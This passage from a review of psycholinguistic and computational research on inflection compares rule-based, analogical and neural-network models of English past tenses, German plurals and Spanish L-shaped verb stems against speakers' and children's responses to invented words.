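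This result is unsurprising under summed similarity. If *ploamph* were equally far from all 422 verbs in the network's training set, 341 of which take *-ed*, Nosofsky's formula would give *-ed* a probability of 341/422, or about 0.81. If the vocabulary were 95% regular, as in Daugherty and Seidenberg's English sample, the probability would be 0.95. People supplied *-ed* 8.9 times out of ten, which is between these figures.

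The exemplar models only choose an ending. The 1986 network had to build the whole of *ploamphed* from phonological features, using a single mapping for both the stem and the ending. In most of its strangest answers, it failed to preserve the stem. People also have to say the whole word, so a fair comparison with them would need a model that both chooses the ending and copies the stem.

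## A second set of novel verbs, tested on people and on later networks

In 2003 Albright and Hayes published a test close to the cleaner one that Prasada and Pinker had suggested. Its novel verbs sound normal but differ in how many regular verbs they resemble. Later researchers gave the same verbs to children and to neural networks, so much of the English evidence since then comes from one list of a few dozen words.

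### Building rules from pairs of verbs

Albright and Hayes chose their verbs with the help of a computer program, the Minimal Generalization Learner, which builds the graded rules that they attribute to speakers. Their 2002 paper, *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, describes how it works. The program's input is a list of present and past forms, written as sounds, with no verb marked as regular or irregular.

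The program first makes a rule for each word from its pair of forms. It compares *bleed* with *bled* and records that *ee* changes to *e* between *bl* and *d*. *Read* and its past tense (pronounced *red*) give the same change between *r* and *d*. The program can merge two rules that make the same change, working outwards from the vowel and keeping whatever their contexts share. Here both have a *d* on the right. On the left, *l* and *r* are different sounds, but both belong to a small class of consonants called liquids, so the program keeps "liquid". Anything further out, such as the *b* of *bleed*, becomes a variable that any sounds can fill. The merged rule changes *ee* to *e* after any liquid and before a final *d*. The method is called "minimal generalization" because the merged rule is only as broad as the two verbs require.

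The program repeats this over the whole vocabulary. Very different verbs share almost nothing except the change itself, so comparing them yields very broad rules. Without help, the program would still treat the three pronunciations of *-ed* as separate changes, so Albright and Hayes gave it a list of sound sequences that cannot end an English word, such as *dd* and *pd*. When "add *d*" turns *need* into *needd*, the program compares this with *needed* and infers that English inserts a vowel there. With a few such repairs, the single rule "add *d* to any word" covers every regular verb.

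Pinker and Prince's 1988 sketch of a rule learner merged rules in much the same way. But it discarded the intermediate rules once it had found the most general one, as Hayes (2000), in *A Phonologist’s View of the Past Tense Controversy*, pointed out. The Minimal Generalization Learner keeps them all and scores each one. A rule's *scope* is the number of known verbs that fit its context, and its *hits* are the verbs for which it gives the right answer. Hits divided by scope would be a natural score, but it would rate five successes out of five as highly as a thousand out of a thousand. The program therefore lowers the score when the evidence is thin:

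$$p^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{scope} + 1} \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = p^* - z\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{\text{scope}}}$$

Here $z$ comes from a statistical table and depends on how cautious the modeller wants to be. At the setting Hayes used, five out of five gets a confidence of 0.825 and a thousand out of a thousand gets 0.999.

The novel verb *gleed* has a liquid before *ee* and a *d* after it, so the rule from *bleed* and *read* applies and gives *gled*. Suppose the program was trained on five verbs of this shape, of which *bleed*, *breed*, *lead* and *read* change their vowel and *plead* becomes *pleaded*. The rule then has four hits in a scope of five, so $p^*$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The square root is 0.194 and $z$ is about 0.74, so the confidence is 0.61. Rules that add *-ed* also apply to *gleed* and give *gleeded*. The program scores each past tense by the best rule that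 produces it.

Hayes published the scores for a near-twin of *gleed* from Prasada and Pinker's list, pronounced *cleed*. *Cleeded* scored 0.913 and *cled* 0.607, which is what four hits out of five would give. Leaving the verb unchanged scored 0.045. Of Prasada and Pinker's participants, 83% had volunteered *cleeded* and 42% *cled*. (The figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people gave both.)

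Hayes calls a sound context in which a change works more reliably than elsewhere an *island of reliability*. Nobody disputed that irregular patterns have them, since people say *splung* for *spling* but do not change the vowel of just any verb. The new claim was that *-ed* has them too. English verbs that end in *f*, *s*, *sh* or the *th* of *bath* are always regular, so the program rates *blafed* as almost certain. It also rates *-ed* very highly for verbs that end in a short vowel and *p*, such as Prasada and Pinker's *plip*. Hayes lists nineteen existing verbs of this kind, including *stop*, *drop*, *slip* and *chip*, and all are regular. The rule based on them scores 0.967, against 0.910 for the general rule that adds *-ed* to any verb.

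### Adults rate some regular forms above others

On the strict dual-route account, one rule produces all regular past tenses, so these islands should make no difference to speakers. Albright and Hayes tested this with 41 one-syllable verbs built from common English beginnings and endings. According to the program, some should sound especially good with *-ed* (*blafe*, *wiss*) and others with an irregular change (*spling*, *gleed*). A third group should sound good both ways (*bize*, *rife*), and the rest had no strong support for either (*gude*, *tark*).

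In one experiment, people heard a verb in context and filled in a blank, as in "My friend Sam ___ once, and he loved it." In another, they rated suggested past tenses from 1 to 7. They strongly preferred *-ed* overall, but they liked some regular forms more than others, largely those the program scored highly. For regular forms, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.745 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.695 with the share of people who volunteered each form. The correlations were lower for irregular forms, at 0.570 for ratings and 0.333 for volunteered answers.

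Albright and Hayes found some competition between regular and irregular past tenses, in both directions, but not enough to account for the whole effect on regular forms. This weakens the defence of the single rule that *splinged* sounds bad only because *splung* sounds so good. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children’s Acquisition of the English Past-Tense*, quote partial correlations from the adult ratings, controlling for other factors, of 0.58 for resemblance to regular verbs and 0.49 for resemblance to irregular ones. They also note that the ratings of past tenses had almost no correlation (0.006) with ratings of the bare stems. None of these stems is particularly ugly, so the ugliness that troubled Prasada and Pinker cannot explain a difference between *blafed* and *guded*.

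Hayes reports that Albright also found signs of islands for *-ed* in Prasada and Pinker's own data. Albright tested Italian speakers as well, using novel verbs with the most common Italian verb ending, *-are*. Three verbs whose stems ended in a way that nearly guarantees *-are* got average ratings of 72 to 83 out of 100, while three without such support got 46 to 54. These six verbs are only examples, but across all the *-are* forms, the program's scores and people's ratings correlated at 0.48.

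These findings count against one uniform rule, and Albright and Hayes argued that they also count against pure analogy. They ran a version of Nosofsky's exemplar model on the same verbs. It missed patterns that depend on an abstract property of the stem, such as ending in a certain class of consonant, and it favoured implausible past tenses because of a single very similar verb. The comparison with people is sound, but Albright and Hayes had picked the verbs so that their own program's predictions would vary widely, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain for that program than for a rival.

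### Children from three to ten

Adults may guess that an experimenter does not want *-ed* forty times in a row, and start to vary their answers. Young children are less likely to do this, and they are still learning the past tense. In 2010 the psychologist Ben Ambridge asked children to judge past tenses of Albright and Hayes's verbs. According to Blything and colleagues' summary, children aged six to seven and nine to ten both preferred irregular forms for verbs that resembled irregular ones, but only the older group liked *-ed* better on verbs that resembled regular ones. The younger children may not yet have known enough regular verbs, or may have found it hard to rate words on a scale.

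Blything and colleagues therefore asked children to produce the forms. They tested 72 children in Manchester, eighteen in each of four age groups, the youngest aged three to four. The children watched cartoons of animals doing odd things and completed sentences containing forty of the verbs, such as "Everyday he bredges. So yesterday he...". The researchers analysed only the responses that were regular or irregular past tenses, and 94% of those were regular.

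Children were more likely to use *-ed* on verbs that resembled known regular verbs. This held for both of the measures of resemblance that the researchers tried:

| Effect of resemblance to regular verbs | Coefficient | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by confidence of the best graded rule | 44.87 | 19.88 to 69.86 | 3.52 |
| Measured by summed similarity to stored verbs | 11.99 | 1.94 to 22.05 | 2.34 |

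The two coefficients are on different scales, so only their z values are comparable. The first coefficient means that an extra hundredth of confidence multiplied the odds of *-ed* by about 1.6, which is a large effect because islands can differ by several hundredths. The effect was stronger in younger children by the summed-similarity measure, but age made no difference by the graded-rule measure.

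The experiment produced less usable data than its 72 children and forty verbs might suggest. Many of the younger children answered "he bredges" or said something unclassifiable, and in the youngest group only about 31% of the trials yielded a usable past tense. Irregular answers made up 4% of all trials, or roughly 115, and the analysis depends on how these differ from the regular answers. It also found no reliable effect of resemblance to irregular verbs, although all the theories predict one. Blything and colleagues suspect that their task encouraged children to use *-ed*. That may be so, but an experiment that misses an expected effect is weaker support for a disputed one, so the adult results are firmer evidence.

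Blything and colleagues present their findings as support for the single-route account. They later concede that graded rules would explain the findings equally well, because under both accounts *-ed* becomes more likely as the number of similar regular verbs grows.

### Graded rules against stored verbs

In 2014, Rácz, Beckner and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*, using their own, larger set of 316 novel verbs, each resembling one of five irregular families. They analysed the choices of 102 Americans, who saw each verb with two possible past tenses, such as *skrided* and *skrode*. People chose the irregular form much more often than they produce one unprompted. They chose *-ed* only 52% of the time for verbs like *drive* and 58% for verbs like *sing*, but 83% for verbs like *cut*. The last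 figure agrees with Berko's finding that no adult left *mot* unchanged.

The exemplar model predicted these choices better than the Minimal Generalization Learner did, with a rank correlation of 0.50 against 0.39. *Hurt* is the only English verb that supports leaving *vurt* unchanged, and one verb hardly affects a rule's confidence. Yet people used *-ed* on *vurt* and *slurt* less often than the rules predicted, so a single similar verb did influence them. The rules did better on *quine*, for which people mostly chose *quined*, as predicted. *Line*, *mine* and *whine* are all regular, although *shine–shone* might have suggested *quone*. The exemplar model's predictions varied with details such as the consonants at the start of the verb.

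A statistical model that used both sets of predictions fitted people's choices better than one that used either set alone. Rácz and colleagues conclude that speakers both generalise over stored words and form more abstract patterns, with the two processes working side by side. This seems the most sensible reading, though the exemplar model had an advantage here. Like the participants, it compared the regular form with the irregular one on offer, whereas the rule program scored only how well *-ed* works for such verbs.

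### When speakers store regular forms

These results conflict with the strict dual-route account but fit the milder version. In 2002 the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a debate in which Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman defended the milder version against McClelland and Patterson. McClelland and Patterson said that the theory of a separate rule makes three predictions: the rule should apply uniformly to all verbs, children should acquire *-ed* suddenly, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately from memory. They argued that a network predicts the opposite in each case. Pinker and Ullman replied that their theory allows that speakers may well keep regular forms in memory, and claims "only that they do not have to". If *slipped* and *chipped* are in memory, they can support *plipped* by analogy, and people's ratings will reflect this resemblance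 even though a rule is also available.

Blything and colleagues object that this is just the single-route account "with a default rule bolted on", and that nobody has specified when speakers use the rule and when they use analogy. They consider the two accounts almost indistinguishable, but they propose one test. If irregular forms always come from analogy and regular forms only sometimes do, resemblance should matter more for irregular forms. In the adult ratings, it mattered slightly less for irregular forms (0.49) than for regular ones (0.58), but with about forty verbs, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

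Regular and irregular verbs differ in how quickly people process them, in how language disorders affect them and in brain scans. Hayes noted in 2000 that these differences might arise only because people store unpredictable forms more firmly. If so, the differences would show little about how people inflect new verbs.

The criticism that the accounts are indistinguishable is fair for verbs like *blafe* and *gude*, which resemble existing words, but less fair for verbs with no close neighbours. For those verbs, an account with a default rule still predicts that people will confidently add *-ed*, while the prediction of an account with analogy alone depends on how the associative mechanism treats remote words. Albright and Hayes chose verbs that sound ordinary, so their results cannot settle this. Even in the group with the least support, *pank* rhymes with *thank* and *tark* with *bark*. Their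 study shows that resemblance affects regular forms within the normal range of English words, but it does not repeat the *ploamph* test.

The Minimal Generalization Learner passes that test. It produces the right past tenses for *ploamph* and *smairg* because its broadest rule applies to any word. It also handles "to out-Bach" for speakers who end the composer's name with the German *ch*. No English verb ends in that sound, but the program describes sounds by their features, and *ch* shares enough features with *f* and *k* for a rule about those consonants to cover it. An earlier version, trained on 2,181 verbs, agreed with people at 0.75 on Prasada and Pinker's full list of sixty, though this figure may partly reflect a general preference for *-ed*. The program has an advantage over the 1986 network here because it didn't have to learn to copy the stem. Albright and Hayes designed the rules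 so that each contains a variable that carries the stem over unchanged.

### A network that inflects nearly every verb

For many linguists, Pinker and Prince's critique had settled the question of networks. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, reopened it with an *encoder–decoder*, a design from machine translation. The encoder reads the verb one sound at a time and represents each sound as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, which training adjusts. *Slit* and *silt*, which had no triples in common in the 1986 code, use the same embeddings here in a different order. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time. At each step, a mechanism called *attention* gives it information from the most relevant parts of the input. The network doesn't need hand-supplied feature triples or a separate program to spell out the answer.

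Kirov and Cotterell took 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held out a random tenth for the final test. After a hundred passes through the training verbs, their network got 99.9% of the regular ones and 97.6% of the irregular ones right. It got 98.9% of the held-out regular verbs right, while the 1986 network managed about two-thirds by Pinker and Prince's strict count. It got only 28.6% of the held-out irregular verbs right, but this is not a defect, because a person who had never heard *threw* would also say *throwed*, as the network did. Some of the irregular verbs it got right had past tenses such as *withdrew*, a prefixed form of a verb in training, and *slung*, which follows the pattern of *flung* and *clung*.

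The few errors on held-out regular verbs all changed a single vowel, as in *thin–thun* and *drawl–drooled*, and none resembled *membled*. When Kirov and Cotterell trained one network to produce several verb forms at once, including *walking* and *walks*, it learned the past tense in fewer passes, presumably because the endings share rules of pronunciation. Pinker and Prince had complained that the 1986 design could not share knowledge in this way. Their objection about *ring* and *wring* still applies, since this network also receives only sounds.

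This refutes the claim that networks cannot learn the regular past tense. But the held-out verbs were a random sample of the same vocabulary as the training verbs, so they were new only in the weaker sense, like Daugherty and Seidenberg's rare verbs. Kirov and Cotterell also ran the network on Albright and Hayes's novel verbs. The rank correlation between the network's probabilities and the share of people who produced each form was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The Minimal Generalization Learner's correlations were slightly lower, at 0.35 and 0.36.

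### Equal accuracy, different generalisation

Those correlations came from a single trained network, and a different random start (a different *seed*) could have led to a different result. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained twenty networks of the same design, ten on Kirov and Cotterell's verbs and ten on Albright and Hayes's slightly larger list. On real verbs, average accuracy was over 99% for both lists and hardly varied between seeds. On the novel verbs, the networks' correlation with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's network had, by chance, matched people more closely than networks of this design typically do.

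Part of the reason is how these networks distribute probability. For *nold*, one network gave *nolded* a probability of 0.987, *nelt* 0.012 and everything else almost nothing. If nearly every regular form scores above 0.98, the ranking of *nolded* against other verbs' regular forms depends on tiny differences, which vary from seed to seed. Corkery and colleagues therefore also compared how the networks ranked the forms of each verb. The networks nearly always agreed on the most likely form, usually the regular one, but hardly ever on the second most likely.

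One could treat each network as a speaker and compare a group of networks with a group of people. Corkery and colleagues trained fifty networks and pooled their answers. The table gives rank correlations between the networks' output and people's answers and ratings. The middle column is an average over ten networks.

| Compared with | Minimal Generalization Learner | Single network | Fifty networks pooled |
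|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forms people produced | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Irregular forms people produced | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ratings of regular forms | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Ratings of irregular forms | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Pooling helped with people's regular forms, but the older rule program did better on the other three comparisons, and on six of the eight when Corkery and colleagues added ordinary linear correlations. The pooled networks also used irregular forms too often. For four verbs they produced an irregular form more often than the regular one, while people did so only for *chind*. People tended to leave *chind* unchanged, whereas the networks changed it to *chound*.

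Networks trained for ten passes instead of a hundred matched people better on the novel verbs, with average correlations rising to 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. But they got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an adult English speaker would.

Despite the low correlation, nearly all the networks' answers were either the regular form or an irregular one that Albright and Hayes had thought plausible, and the networks gave fewer odd answers than people did. But they did not reproduce people's finer preferences. The variation between seeds matters more for the question of generalisation. Twenty networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy on real verbs gave different second choices for new ones, so high accuracy on the training data did not determine how a network would generalise. Corkery and colleagues looked inside one network and found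 that it grouped verbs by their final sounds. It placed *stip* among regular verbs like *strip* and *grip*, but still turned it into *stup*.

Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, reviewed this and later work and concluded that modern networks still have the old faults when compared with children. A child works out the past tense with a vocabulary of perhaps 500 to 1,000 words of all kinds, while Kirov and Cotterell's network trained on about 3,500 verbs. Children often say *goed* but almost never say *wope* for *wiped*, and newer designs, including a transformer, still made too many errors like *wope* in English and Arabic. Kirov and Cotterell had seen individual irregular verbs switch back and forth between training passes. But when other researchers gave the same design a vocabulary that grew gradually, as a child's does,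 it did not show children's temporary decline on irregular verbs.

Payne and Kodner call these faults "innate" to networks as a class. A handful of designs is too few to support that claim, especially as most of them learned from bare word lists. The faults also concern how networks learn and what errors they make, not whether they can extend *-ed* to an unfamiliar verb.

Neither Kirov and Cotterell nor Corkery and colleagues ran Prasada and Pinker's 1993 verbs on the encoder–decoder, and Payne and Kodner's short review lists no such test. It is unclear whether anyone else has. Corkery and colleagues suggested such a test as a next step, using novel words less like real ones, such as "to out-Gorbachev". *Ploamph* would be a reasonable test for this design, since its sounds are familiar, only their order is new, and attention gives the decoder access to each of them. "Out-Bach" would be harder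 because the network learns a separate embedding for each sound. It would have no trained embedding for a *ch* that never occurs in its English verbs, and no list of features to connect that sound with *k* or *f*.

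## German plurals and Spanish verb stems: patterns that are not the most common

In English, *-ed* is both the default and the most common pattern, so a speaker who says *ploamphed* may be applying a rule or just following the majority of verbs. A clearer test would be a rare pattern that speakers extend to words unlike any they know. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether the German plural has such a pattern.

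### The rarest ending in German

German nouns form their plural in five main ways, three of which can also change the stem vowel (an *umlaut*, as in *Kuh–Kühe*, "cow"). McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, give these frequencies:

| Ending | Example | Share of different nouns (types) | Share of all occurrences (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *-(e)n* | *Strasse–Strassen* (street) | 48% | 45% |
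| *-e* | *Hund–Hunde* (dog) | 27% | 21% |
| none | *Daumen–Daumen* (thumb) | 17% | 29% |
| *-er* | *Kind–Kinder* (child) | 4% | 3% |
| *-s* | *Auto–Autos* (car) | 4% | 2% |

No plural ending in German applies to a majority of nouns. Gender and sound help to predict the plural (most feminine nouns take *-(e)n*, for example), but there are many exceptions. *Kind* becomes *Kinder*, while *Wind* becomes *Winde*.

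The psychologist Gary Marcus, with Pinker and three linguists, argued in *German inflection* (Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1995) that the default is *-s*, citing the variety of words that take it. The Mann family are *die Manns*, although the plural of *Mann* ("man") is *Männer*. The car model Kadett becomes *Kadetts*, although cadets are *Kadetten*. Acronyms take *-s* (*GmbHs*, limited companies), and so do shortened words (*Wessis*, West Germans), words that imitate noises (*Wauwaus*, dogs), conjunctions used as nouns (*Wenns und Abers*, "ifs and buts") and many recent loanwords. These words do not sound alike, and some rhyme with nouns that take another ending. The plural of *Riff* ("reef") is *Riffs*, but the plural of *Kniff* ("trick") is *Kniffe*.

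Frequency cannot explain this use of *-s*, because the ending is rare, and neither can similarity in sound. According to Marcus and colleagues, all these words have in common is that speakers cannot retrieve a plural for them from memory, which is when a default applies.

The evidence from surnames is weaker than it looks, because a learner that knows which words are surnames could learn from examples that they take *-s*, without having any default. Marcus and his colleagues had granted this in an earlier conference paper, *German Inflection* (Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1993). But they maintained that such a learner would have no reason to put *-s* on an ordinary noun just because it sounds strange. Strange-sounding ordinary nouns are therefore the best test of their claim, since a network should prefer the common endings for them.

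### Ratings of *Pind* and *Fnöhk*

Marcus and colleagues made up 24 one-syllable nouns. Twelve rhyme with existing nouns that do not take *-s* (*Pind*, like *Kind* and *Wind*), and twelve rhyme with nothing in German (*Fnöhk*, *Plaupf*, *Bneik*). Each participant saw some of them as ordinary nouns, some as surnames and some as foreign words. In a typical case, the participant read a sentence about a little thingamajig called a *Klot*, then rated further sentences containing *Klote*, *Klots* and the other possible plurals. For each noun, the researchers compared each participant's rating of the *-s* plural with their highest rating of any other plural. The averages below come from the 40 speakers in the conference paper, with 5 as the best score.

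| Noun presented as | *-s*, rhyming | *-s*, non-rhyming | Best other ending, rhyming | Best other ending, non-rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noun | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Surname | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Foreign word | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

For ordinary nouns, *-s* sounded better when the noun rhymed with no existing word, while the other endings sounded worse. Marcus and colleagues reasoned that every ending should have sounded worse if all plurals came from one associative memory. For surnames, *-s* clearly sounded best, and rhyme did not affect how good it sounded.

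The full 1995 study, with 48 participants, had a similar outcome. They rated the *-s* plural highest for seven of the twelve non-rhyming nouns but for only two of the rhyming ones.

German *-s* is a much weaker default than English *-ed*. English speakers added *-ed* to Prasada and Pinker's strangest verbs 89% of the time. In the conference paper, German speakers rated *-s* above every other ending in only 31% of their judgements of strange-sounding ordinary nouns, and tied with the best in another 24%. This comparison was strict because it set *-s* against the best of several other endings, but the evidence for a default in ordinary nouns is a shift of a few tenths of a point in the ratings.

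### A default that lowers accuracy

If *-s* is a default, a model with a default should predict German plurals better than one without. Nakisa and Hahn tested this on 8,598 real nouns in *Where Defaults Don't Help* (1996). They left out compounds, whose plural depends only on the last part, which raised the share of *-s* from 3.9% to 6.6%. They trained three simple classifiers on half of the nouns. One copied the plural of the most similar known noun, one was Nosofsky's exemplar model and one was a network with a hidden layer. Given only the sounds of the remaining nouns, the classifiers chose the correct plural class out of fifteen for 71.0%, 75.0% and 83.5% of them, respectively.

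Nakisa and Hahn then built a second version of each classifier along the lines that Marcus and colleagues proposed. They removed the *-s* nouns from its memory and added a rule that supplies *-s* when memory fails. For the first classifier, memory failed if no known noun was within a certain distance of the new one. For the exemplar model, it failed if no plural class was probable enough, and for the network, if none was active enough. Even at the best threshold they could find, the version with the default rule did slightly worse than the original, by 0.8 points for the first classifier, 0.4 for the exemplar model and between one and about two for the network.

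They used two invented languages to show when a default rule would help. In the first, each of the five plural classes formed a cluster of similar-sounding nouns, and a default rule only made the results worse. In the second, four classes formed clusters and the default nouns were everywhere, including right beside the clusters. If a default noun is just outside a cluster, its nearest neighbour is likely to belong to that cluster, so a plain classifier gets its plural wrong and the rule can correct it. Default nouns far from any cluster don't need the rule, because their neighbours are default nouns too. German nouns with *-s* plurals were not scattered in a way that made the rule useful, so it spoiled more plurals than it corrected.

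The plain classifiers did not do well on *-s* either. The nearest-neighbour model with a default did best when the default never applied, so it got all of the roughly 290 test nouns in *-s* wrong. The plain version, which had *-s* nouns in memory, gave only about 35 more correct answers out of 4,325. Nakisa and Hahn also acknowledge that their data contained no surnames, acronyms or shortened words, which are the main reason for proposing a default. Their result shows that a learner of ordinary German nouns has little reason to have one.

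### What speakers say

People who find *Klots* acceptable may still say *Klote* themselves. In *No default plural marker in Modern High German*, Zaretsky, Müller and Lange (2016) presented the same 24 invented nouns to 585 adults as ordinary nouns and asked them to write down the first plural that came to mind. The share of *-s* was 8% for rhyming nouns and 16% for non-rhyming ones. Marcus and colleagues would predict this doubling, but *-(e)n* rose by as many points, from 20% to 28%, and *-e* without an umlaut made up nearly half the answers for both kinds of noun. Feminine nouns took *-(e)n* more often, as they do in real German. In a statistical model that included gender, final sound and other properties of the nouns, rhyme had no significant effect on any ending.

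Zaretsky and colleagues concluded that German has no default plural. They also criticised the 1995 study as too small, calculating that it needed at least 128 participants instead of 48. That figure appears to assume that each person took part in only one condition, but each participant rated several kinds of noun, and this design needs fewer people. The difference in task therefore seems a better explanation for the conflicting results.

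McCurdy and colleagues checked this by giving 150 speakers both tasks. They presented every noun as neuter, because earlier work had found no strong majority ending for neuter nouns of one syllable. Speakers produced *-s* for 4.2% of rhyming nouns and 6.4% of non-rhyming ones, while *-(e)n* rose from 25.0% to 34.7%. In a third of cases, people rated a plural they had not produced above the one they had, so the task makes a difference. But *-s* also got low ratings, averaging 2.5 out of 5 even on non-rhyming nouns, against 3.8 for *-(e)n* and 3.5 for *-e*.

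McCurdy and colleagues suspect that surnames, which always take *-s*, made that ending seem more acceptable throughout the 1995 study. They cite a reanalysis by Hahn and Nakisa, who found that people had rated *-s* much higher for family names than for other names, such as first names. This suggests that speakers associate *-s* with surnames in particular, a link that an associative memory could learn.

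An objection that Marcus and colleagues made to an earlier study could also apply here. They argued that speakers treat a noun shown on its own as an ordinary German word and inflect it by analogy, so they never use the default. This may be true of *Pind*. But their theory predicts that *Fnöhk* will remind speakers of too few similar nouns for analogy, so they will use the default. Marcus and colleagues could reply that *Fnöhk* still has one syllable, like many nouns that take *-e*, so speakers can still inflect it by analogy with nouns they remember. In that case, these 24 nouns could not reveal a default even if German had one.

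Speakers used *-(e)n* in a more surprising way than *-s*. Although *-(e)n* is the most common plural ending in German, only 3% of the neuter nouns and 14% of the one-syllable nouns in McCurdy and colleagues' data take it. Yet speakers used it for more than a third of the strange neuter nouns. They extended a pattern that is rare among such nouns, as Marcus and colleagues expected them to do with *-s*. Peter Indefrey had argued in *Some problems with the lexical status of nondefault inflection* (1999) that *-(e)n* and *-e* spread to new nouns more freely than analogy can explain. His examples include words whose sound rules out *-s*, such as the letter *X* (plural *Xe*) and the acronym *MAZ* (*MAZen*, magnetic recordings). A default should be available when no other ending applies, so *-s* does not quite fit that role.

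### The same nouns in a network

The 1995 article also predicted that networks would extend whatever patterns are frequent. McCurdy and colleagues tested this on the encoder–decoder that Kirov and Cotterell had used for English verbs. They trained it on most of a set of 11,243 German nouns, spelled letter by letter and marked for gender, and repeated the training from 25 random starts. The networks got 88.8% of the held-out real nouns right. Of the five endings, they did worst on *-s*. They did much better on *-er*, which is just as rare but occurs in a narrower range of words. The table compares the networks' answers for the invented nouns with those of the two groups of speakers. The row for *-e* includes forms with an umlaut.

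| Share of plurals (rhyming → non-rhyming nouns) | Zaretsky and colleagues' speakers | McCurdy and colleagues' speakers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *-e* | 60% → 54% | 45.3% → 44.7% | 68.3% → 91.7% |
| *-(e)n* | 20% → 28% | 25.0% → 34.7% | 6.3% → 3.3% |
| *-er* | 12% → 3% | 17.4% → 6.7% | 21.7% → 2.7% |
| *-s* | 8% → 16% | 4.2% → 6.4% | 3.7% → 2.3% |

The networks' default ending was *-e*. This was reasonable, because *-e* is the plural ending of 52% of neuter nouns in the data and 73% of nouns that rhyme with the invented ones. It is not the most common ending overall, so the networks had learned which ending is usual in this context. But they used *-e* even more for strange nouns, whereas speakers used the less usual endings more. The networks' preferences did not reliably match speakers' from noun to noun for any ending.

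The figure of 92% exaggerates the difference somewhat. Each network gives only its most probable answer, so if all 25 gave *-e* a probability of 60% for *Fnöhk*, all 25 would still answer *-e*. But this cannot explain the near absence of *-(e)n*, because McCurdy and colleagues hardly ever found it even among the five most probable answers for each noun. The lower-ranked answers included many forms that no German would produce, such as *Bneikme* for *Bneik* and *Fspern* for *Spert*.

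Marcus and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that a network would extend the common ending where people extend rarer ones, even though the network tested was far more capable than those of 1995. But their account of German was too simple, because speakers do not single out *-s*. The result supports the dual-route account less than it might seem, because that account explains people's behaviour with a single default rule, and German speakers do not show one.

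The networks' failure also does not show that similarity fails in general. *Modeling human-like morphological prediction* (Rosen, 2022) applied a model based mainly on analogy to the same nouns. The model scores known nouns by their frequency and the sound features they share with the new noun, then compares the best candidates for each ending. For *Pind*, the top candidates were *Kind* for *-er* (0.47) and *Wind* for *-e* (0.39). Across all nouns and endings, the model's scores correlated at 0.90 with speakers' choices, but much of this agreement comes from getting the common endings right. For single endings, the correlation was 0.58 for *-s* and only 0.34 for *-(e)n*. Rosen also chose the model's settings to fit the speakers, and the settings that worked best on real nouns produced too much *-s* on invented ones. Analogy can thus produce a spread of answers like that of German speakers,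 but it is less clear that it predicts their choices. Albright and Hayes's program of graded rules did no better in Rosen's test, leaving too many nouns unchanged and almost never using *-er*.

### A transformer, and verbs with a missing form

*Falling Through the Gaps* (Beser, 2021) tested whether a transformer would behave more like people than the older design. On real German nouns, both designs did best with *-(e)n*, the most common ending, and poorly with *-s*. On the 24 invented nouns, neither design's choices correlated strongly with those of McCurdy and colleagues' speakers.

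Beser added a case in which speakers do not extend a pattern. In Russian, 63 verbs, including the one for "to vacuum", have no accepted form for "I" in the present tense, though similar verbs do, and speakers who try to produce one get stuck. Both networks supplied a form for these verbs. Their average confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.86 in the older design and from 0.46 to 0.39 in the transformer, a change Beser did not consider significant. Beser concluded that both designs reproduce the frequencies in their training data, and that networks need more built-in structure to learn rules as people do.

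The German part supports the claim about frequencies. The Russian part is less convincing, because the networks lacked evidence that a Russian speaker has. A speaker may hear people talk about vacuuming for years without ever hearing the "I" form, and could notice its absence. The networks learned from a list of verbs that all had an "I" form, so they could not learn that some verbs lack one.

### *Pongo* and *ponga*

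Spanish has a minority pattern of another kind, which concerns the forms of a verb that share a stem. These are the present-tense forms of *poner*, "to put":

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |
| we | ponemos | **pong**amos |
| you (plural) | ponéis | **pong**áis |
| they | ponen | **pong**an |

The stem *pong-* appears throughout the subjunctive (the mood used for wishes and doubts, among other things) and in only one indicative form, *pongo* ("I put"). Neither sound nor meaning explains why *pongo* shares its stem with the subjunctive. Linguists call such a pattern a *morphome*, and they call this one "L-shaped" because the forms make an L in the table. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow it. The pattern is not a default, but it poses a similar problem, because a learner can extend it to a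 new verb only by learning which forms share a stem.

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) compared five transformer designs on this pattern. Each network received two forms of a verb with their grammatical labels, and the label of a third form it had to produce. For instance, it might have to produce *pongas* from *pongo* and *ponga*.

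The designs differed in how they handled the labels. A transformer does not represent the order of symbols by default, so it would treat *pongo* and *gopon* as the same input. Designers therefore add a position code to each symbol. Letters need this code, but a label such as "first person singular subjunctive" means the same wherever it stands. Two of the designs numbered the labels along with the letters. The other three gave every label the same fixed position and differed only in how they represented its content.

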